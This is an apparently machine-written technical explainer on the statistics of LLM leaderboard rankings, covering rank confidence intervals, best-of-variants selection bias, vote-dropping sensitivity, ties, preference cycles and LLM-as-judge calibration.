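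The new leaderboard gives each model a raw rank, which is its place by score, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is the old optimistic rank. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper confidence limit is above the model's lower confidence limit. Fable 5's spread among September's top ten, calculated from the rounded figures, ran from first to sixth.

LMArena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under that rule, models that clearly differ can count as tied. In mid-November, Gemini 4 Argon had a spread of 1–3 and Fable 5 had 3–10. These spreads overlap at third place because each model could plausibly be third, though not both in the same ranking. But Argon's score was 18 points higher, or 5.5 standard errors, and their score intervals were 9 points apart.

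Testing the differences between models directly is more accurate. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes how existing methods do this for benchmarks. These methods test every pair of models, correct for the number of tests, and certify the pairs in which one model is clearly better. A model's best possible rank is then one plus the number of models certified as better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number certified as worse. Arena's spread uses the same counting, but with non-overlapping score intervals instead of a test of each difference. The same calculations would apply to Scale AI's Bradley-Terry rankings.

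### Hundreds of models and repeated looks

Even if every assumption holds, about 5% of 95% confidence intervals miss the true score. On a list of 427 models, that is about 21 intervals, with no way to tell which. A model's rank depends on every model's score, so strictly, ranking requires all the intervals to be correct at once. *Chatbot Arena* proposed a chi-square correction for this, but found it conservative and reported results with and without it. For 427 models, the correction would extend each interval to about 22 standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the models, would need only about 3.9.

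Arena's help page describes the rank spread as a "range of possible ranks", but a spread built from uncorrected intervals can miss the true rank. The strict overlap rule partly compensates for this. Among five equally strong models with equal and independent errors, the chance that at least one pair of intervals fails to overlap is just under 5%. With ten such models, it is about 15%.

The top score also tends to be too high, because the model that gets it has usually benefited from luck. If ten equally strong models each have a 95% interval of ±5 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average, and that model's interval will contain its true strength only 78% of the time. The bias is smaller when the models differ in strength, and larger for new models, whose scores vary more.

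One way to check for this bias is to watch how the ratings of high-scoring newcomers change as votes accumulate. Three models in September's top ten had fewer than 6,000 votes. By mid-November, Fable 5.1 (Max) had gone from 1504 to 1502, Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) from 1499 to 1493 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1494 to 1497. Several established Claude models also fell by 1 to 3 points, so these three results don't clearly show whether the bias is present.

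Checking a leaderboard repeatedly as results come in also raises the chance of a false claim about rank. In a simulation, Khosravi and Huo tested six equally accurate models on the same benchmark and checked the results 200 times along the way. Methods designed to have a 5% error rate for a single check produced at least one false claim about rank in 30% to 51% of runs. LMArena's policy for public models has a similar weakness. LMArena tests a model until the model has 3,000 votes, or stops earlier if the confidence interval already separates it from its neighbours, so a lucky run can end testing early.

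Khosravi and Huo's remedy uses an imaginary gambler's winnings to measure the evidence that one model is better than another. For each ordered pair of models, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, on each test item, that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The method combines these bets across pairs to rule out whole orderings of the models. It needs every model to answer the same items, so it doesn't work for arena votes. For those, the paper cites a method by Gu and colleagues (2026) that applies a Bonferroni correction to all ordered pairs.

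A leaderboard of 427 models has 181,902 ordered pairs. To be established after a correction for that many comparisons, a difference must be about 5 standard errors, even if the results are checked only once. A 10-point gap then takes about 30,000 direct votes to establish, up from 4,600. Few people need to compare every pair, however. Someone deciding between two models chosen in advance can use the ordinary confidence interval for their difference, provided they also fix the number of votes in advance.

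### The probability of being first

The 73% is the Bayesian probability that Fable 5 is better, assuming that every possible gap was equally likely before the votes came in. A frequentist analysis of the same data gives a two-sided p-value of 0.54, meaning that two equally strong models would show a gap at least this large in 54% of repeated samples. Both figures are valid, but the p-value is not the probability that either model is better.

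The Bayesian approach extends easily to ranks. Draw a plausible true score for each model from a normal distribution with its published mean and standard error, rank the draws, and repeat. The share of draws in which a model comes first is its probability of being the strongest. For September's top ten, with independent errors, the leading candidates are:

| Model | Score | Votes | Probability of being strongest |
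|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ±10 | 3,240 | 5% |

Fable 5.1 was in third place, but its score was so uncertain that it was more likely than second-placed Opus 4.6 to be the strongest, and also more likely to be well down the list. A raw rank and a single error bar don't make this obvious.

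A flat prior favors newcomers because it treats a true score of 1600 as being as likely in advance as one of 1500. Suppose instead that the true scores of leading models cluster around 1495 with a standard deviation of 10 points. This prior lowers Fable 5.1's estimate by about 2 points and Fable 5's by less than 1, and the chance that Fable 5.1 is the stronger of the two falls from 31% to 21%. It also reduces the bias from picking the top score, because it shrinks the least certain scores the most. But the prior has to be based on something, such as the scores of earlier models, and it makes a newcomer that really is a large advance look less impressive until it has more votes.

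## Errors that a rating's variance leaves out

A standard error describes how much a rating would vary if someone collected new votes in the same way. It doesn't cover errors that every such set of votes would share. Statisticians call a shared error bias, and it adds to the variance:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

More votes reduce a rating's variance but not its bias. For example, if something about an arena's voters makes them choose one model 1.4 percentage points too often, its rating will be 10 points too high. The table's figures apply to near-even votes against opponents whose ratings are well measured.

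| Votes | 95% interval | Typical error (points) | Chance that the interval contains the true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 | 36 | 94% |
| 1,000 | ±22 | 15 | 85% |
| 10,000 | ±7 | 11 | 18% |
| 100,000 | ±2 | 10 | under 1% |

More votes narrow a rating's interval but don't remove the bias. At 100 votes the interval is so wide that the bias hardly matters, but by 100,000 it is so narrow that it almost certainly misses the true rating. A Bayesian rating such as Glicko has the same problem, because its rating deviation shrinks at the same rate as the batch fit's standard error.

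### Choosing the best of many variants

Before a release, a company can test several versions of a model on Arena under hidden names and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4's release, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10. The conference version adds that Meta then publicly released one model, which ranked second.

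Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest score tends to be too high, just as it does at the top of a leaderboard. If $N$ variants have the same strength $\theta$ and each receives $n$ even votes, the highest score is on average

$$\theta + m_N\,\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses 3,000 votes per variant, which gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The last two columns assume that the published score combines the old votes with the new ones.

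| Variants | $m_N$ | Excess at release (points) | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains its true strength | Excess after 2,000 new votes | Excess after 27,000 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 78% | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 50% | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 28% | 8.6 | 1.4 |

Arena replied that its own analysis found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table agrees with this once it is adjusted for ties. If about 40% of human votes are ties, as in the Arena data that *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used, the table's 14.3 points would fall to 11.

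*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger but inconsistent gains from a simulation: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected, fairly, that these numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differ in true strength, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. If the true strengths of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner's score would be about 33 points above the variants' average true strength, with about 28 of those points coming from real strength and 5 from luck.

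The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a developer can benefit from publishing the higher score even when the difference isn't significant. With errors this large, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would be rated about 6 points too high on average.

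The bias from choosing the highest-rated of several variants shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. If each variant started with 3,000 votes, 60% of the bias remains after 2,000 new ones, although Arena says it "quickly goes to zero". Arena planned to label scores "provisional" only until a model had 2,000 new votes, and only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Rating the winner only on votes cast after the choice would remove the bias immediately but widen the interval.

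Collecting new votes doesn't remove the effect of a preference that Arena's voters share. A developer who picks the variant these voters like best gets a real advantage on Arena that may not carry over to other uses. Training on Arena data could have a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In its experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model, so the result doesn't show how much the training would raise a score based on human votes.

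### When two votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence from a single Bradley-Terry fit. In the notation of the sandwich formula, with equal weights, dropping vote $t$ changes the fitted strengths by about

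$$-A^{-1}x_t\,(H_t-p_t)$$

The method ranks the votes by how much each one contributes to the rating gap between two models, drops the most influential ones, and refits the ratings to check whether the order changes. It can miss a ranking that would reverse if a few votes were dropped, because votes with little influence individually can have a large influence together. But it reports a reversal only after the refit confirms it.

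In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets are the most influential votes because $H_t-p_t$ is close to its maximum. But if a model has 4,000 fairly even votes, dropping one such loss raises its rating by only about 0.16 points. The lead was therefore probably a fraction of a point, too small to count as established given the intervals.

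The harder cases are leads that are statistically clear. Suppose two models meet $n$ times and the leader wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the votes. Then

$$\text{lead in standard errors} = 2\delta\sqrt n, \qquad \text{share of votes to drop for a tie} = 2\delta$$

For a 5-point lead, $2\delta$ is 0.014. After 10,000 votes, the lead is 1.4 standard errors. After a million, it is 14 standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. In both cases, removing 1.4% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, erases the lead. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which introduced the general method, also notes that this sensitivity doesn't disappear as the sample grows and can arise even if the statistical model is exactly right.

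A confidence interval describes what would happen with a new random sample, whereas this test looks for the worst possible deletion from the existing one. When Huang and colleagues instead dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial. So the two-vote result doesn't mean that chance would reverse the ranking as easily as a targeted deletion.

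Testing whether a ranking changes when a few votes are dropped is more useful as a warning about bad data. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the ranking, and a standard error doesn't account for rigging. Assigning ranks by interval helped only somewhat, since dropping 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models shared first place.

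The most robust ranking came from MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain this, but larger gaps between the models may also explain much of it. When they removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, the number of votes they had to drop to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Basketball rankings were fragile too, since dropping 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

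### Ties and related models

A rating can also be wrong because the formula that turns votes into strengths is too simple. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) fitted 30 versions of the formula to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. About 20% of the votes were ties.

The plain Bradley-Terry fit counts a tie as half a win. The Rao-Kupper model instead assumes that voters can't tell two answers apart when the difference is below a threshold $\eta$:

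$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j-\eta)}}$$

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the probability that either side wins. If equally strong models tie 20% of the time, the threshold $\eta$ is 0.41, or 70 rating points. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold differ between pairs of models. They build it from a few "factors" per model to avoid estimating a separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs.

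They also allow for correlation between two models' performances by dividing the rating gap by the standard deviation of the difference between those performances. This standard deviation would be small for models with similar strengths and weaknesses, so the better one would win more consistently. Halving it raises the favourite's chance of winning with a 100-point lead from 0.64 to 0.76, which would otherwise take a 200-point lead.

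Both changes improved the fit. To check whether they also improved predictions, the researchers fitted each version to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows errors in the predicted number of ties, which give more weight to pairs that met often. It also shows the divergence between predicted and observed probabilities, which gives every pair equal weight. Lower values are better for both.

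| Rao-Kupper version | Parameters | Error on ties, data used for fitting | Error on ties, new data | Divergence, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 3.16 |
| 10 tie factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 3.17 |
| 20 tie factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 4.14 |
| 20 tie factors and correlations | 3,225 | 15.8 | 67.1 | 4.71 |

Using ten factors halved the error on new ties, but the divergence did not change, which suggests that the gain came mainly from pairs with many votes. The largest version fitted the old data best but predicted the new data no better than a single threshold did, or worse. Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement on ties as two orders of magnitude, but in their table the error on the fitted data falls by about 85%. Adding correlations also made little difference to the Bradley-Terry model, whose error on new data fell from 27.4 to 27.1 while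 its divergence rose from 1.46 to 1.55.

The top models' ranks stayed stable under every version of the formula compared, while lower-ranked models moved more. Including correlations changed the order more than the treatment of ties did. For two mid-ranked models, the choice of formula may therefore matter as much as the printed error bar.

Huang and colleagues note that the usual bootstrap assumes independent votes, but the same people often vote repeatedly. If each person casts ten votes involving a model, and the results of any two have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the model's rating is $1+9\times0.05=1.45$ times the usual figure, so the interval should be about 20% wider. Resampling people instead of single votes would account for this correlation.

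### Cycles that no rating can show

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. If each pair meets 10,000 times, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same rating. It estimates the gap between A and B as 0 ±6 points, although A's 60% win rate against B corresponds to a lead of 70 points. More votes would narrow the interval, but the fit would still predict that A beats B 50% of the time.

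The ratings also depend on how often each pair is compared. If 80% of all votes compare A with B and the other two pairs get 10% each, an unweighted fit puts A 29 points above C and C 29 points above B. If C and A are compared most often instead, C comes first and A last. The models are the same in both cases, and with enough votes both rankings would have narrow intervals. Arena's pair weights would restore the three-way tie.

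*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, when preferences depend on an unobserved factor, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their average chance of winning if every pair is equally likely to be compared. In the paper's tests with uneven pairing, the fitted ranking differed from the ranking by average chance of winning in 107 of 153 conditions.

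Cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent. If three equally large groups rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) offers another explanation, that different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, A might beat B on accuracy while C beats A on style.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings, each accounting for a share of the choices. The method recovered the underlying rankings reliably when there were up to four, but less well when there were five. This recovery probably depends on the mixture having the assumed form, because *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone can't generally identify the types of voter. Asking people to rank three or more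 answers at once would provide the missing information.

A Bayesian method can represent cycles if its statistical model includes them, as in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), but storing a variance beside a single rating isn't enough. It is uncertain how much cycles matter on Arena, but they are probably small on average, since Tang and colleagues found that a richer description of each AI model hardly improved the fit.

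### When a language model replaces the voters

When a judge model casts the votes, paying for more votes can make the confidence intervals very narrow. But the ratings still reflect the judge's preferences, which may differ from people's, and the intervals don't account for that difference.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the simpler case of a judge that marks answers right or wrong. If the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of incorrect ones, a system with true accuracy $\theta$ gets an average score of

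$$p = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$, a system that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. A larger test only measures these wrong values more precisely. If the error rates are known, solving the equation for $\theta$ removes the bias. In practice, people have to label some answers to estimate the error rates, and the number of human labels limits how precisely $\theta$ can be estimated, however many answers the judge grades.

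Random judging errors shrink rating gaps. Suppose a judge agrees with human voters 75% of the time, whichever model wrote the answer they prefer. A model that wins 64% of human votes then wins only 57% of the judge's, and its lead falls from 100 Elo points to 49.

Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models each compare about 25,000 pairs of Arena answers and calculated ratings for 55 models. Strong models tended to be rated too high and weak ones too low. A likely reason is that a judge's verdict doesn't record how close the comparison was. If 60% of people would prefer model A's answer to model B's on every prompt, a perfectly consistent judge might choose A every time, and the fitted gap between their ratings would grow without limit.

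Their remedy keeps the Bradley-Terry fit and replaces each verdict with a probability. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both presentation orders, and the average difference $x$ becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

Human votes on comparisons that don't involve the model under test determine $\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, a difference of 1 point gives a probability of 0.62 and a difference of 4 gives 0.88. This lowered the average error against human ratings from 45.9 points to 17.9 but hardly changed the order of the models.

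To build intervals for the remaining error, Kargi and Salinas used conformal prediction, a method that bases an interval's width on past errors. They randomly chose 27 of the 55 models for calibration and tested the intervals on the other 28, repeating the split five times. For each calibration model $i$, they calculated

$$S_i = \frac{|R_i^{\text{judge}}-R_i^{\text{human}}|}{SE_i}$$

where $SE_i$ is the bootstrap standard error of the judge-based rating. For 90% intervals with 27 calibration models, the method takes the 26th smallest value of $S_i$, that is, the second largest, and calls it $\hat q$. The interval for a new model is its judge-based rating plus or minus $\hat q$ times its own standard error.

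| Result | Win, loss or tie verdicts | Calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Median width of the 90% interval, by judge | 132 to 261 points | 74 to 143 points |
| Intervals containing the human rating, by judge | 88.6% to 97.9% | 92.1% to 96.4% |
| The same for models released later, average of five judges | 77.8% | 93.0% |

Even the narrowest calibrated intervals extend about 37 points on either side of the rating. Each model appeared in about 900 comparisons, and a standard 95% interval from that many evenly split human votes would be about ±23. The conformal interval is wider, even though its nominal coverage is only 90%, because it includes disagreement between the judge and people.

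The 90% guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new model's value of $S$ is no more likely to be unusually large than any calibration model's. The 90% is also an average over models, so the intervals could fail more often for the strongest ones. When Kargi and Salinas reused $\hat q$ on other datasets, coverage fell to 71% on a newer Arena dataset and 82% on a French one. Recalculating $\hat q$ from the new datasets raised both figures to about 94%, but this requires human ratings for some models in each new setting.

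The interval is meant to cover a model's rating on the human leaderboard. If that rating is too high because the developer published the luckiest of 27 variants, the interval will be too high as well.

Judges are least reliable when ranking leading models, where readers most want an answer. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' votes with human votes on 100 English prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.08 to 0.17. People also disagree a lot, and the researchers reached a kappa of only 0.2 when they labelled 200 prompts themselves. Averaging many votes helps, but the ranks of 20 leading models were still uncertain. One judge's rank correlation with people was 0.69, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.92.

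### What Glicko and TrueSkill would fix

Replacing constant-K Elo with Glicko or TrueSkill helps with errors that depend on the amount of evidence behind a rating, but does little about errors in the evidence itself.

| Source of error | Would Glicko or TrueSkill fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | They report the uncertainty but can't remove it | More votes |
| A badly chosen K | Largely | A batch fit, for frozen models |
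| Publishing the best of many variants | No | Rating the winner only on votes cast after the choice |
| A lead that depends on a few votes | No | Checking the most influential votes |
| Ties | TrueSkill partly, Glicko no | A tie model tested on new votes |
| Repeated votes from the same people | No | Resampling people instead of votes |
| Cycles | No | Publishing head-to-head results |
| A judge's systematic errors | No | Human votes for calibration |

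Glicko's prior pulls lucky scores towards the average, but with a starting rating deviation of 350, it would remove less than 0.01 points from the 12.7-point excess for 27 variants. A prior standard deviation of 10 points, based on how much a developer's variants usually differ, would remove about 29%. TrueSkill's draw margin works like a single Rao-Kupper threshold, so it can't represent pairs of models that tie unusually often.

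When a judge model supplies the verdicts, the reported uncertainty can be far too small. After 10,000 comparisons with evenly matched, well-measured opponents, Glicko without drift would give a rating deviation (RD) of about 3.5 points, whether people or a judge model supplied the verdicts. In Kargi and Salinas's test, the uncalibrated judge ratings were off by 46 points on average.
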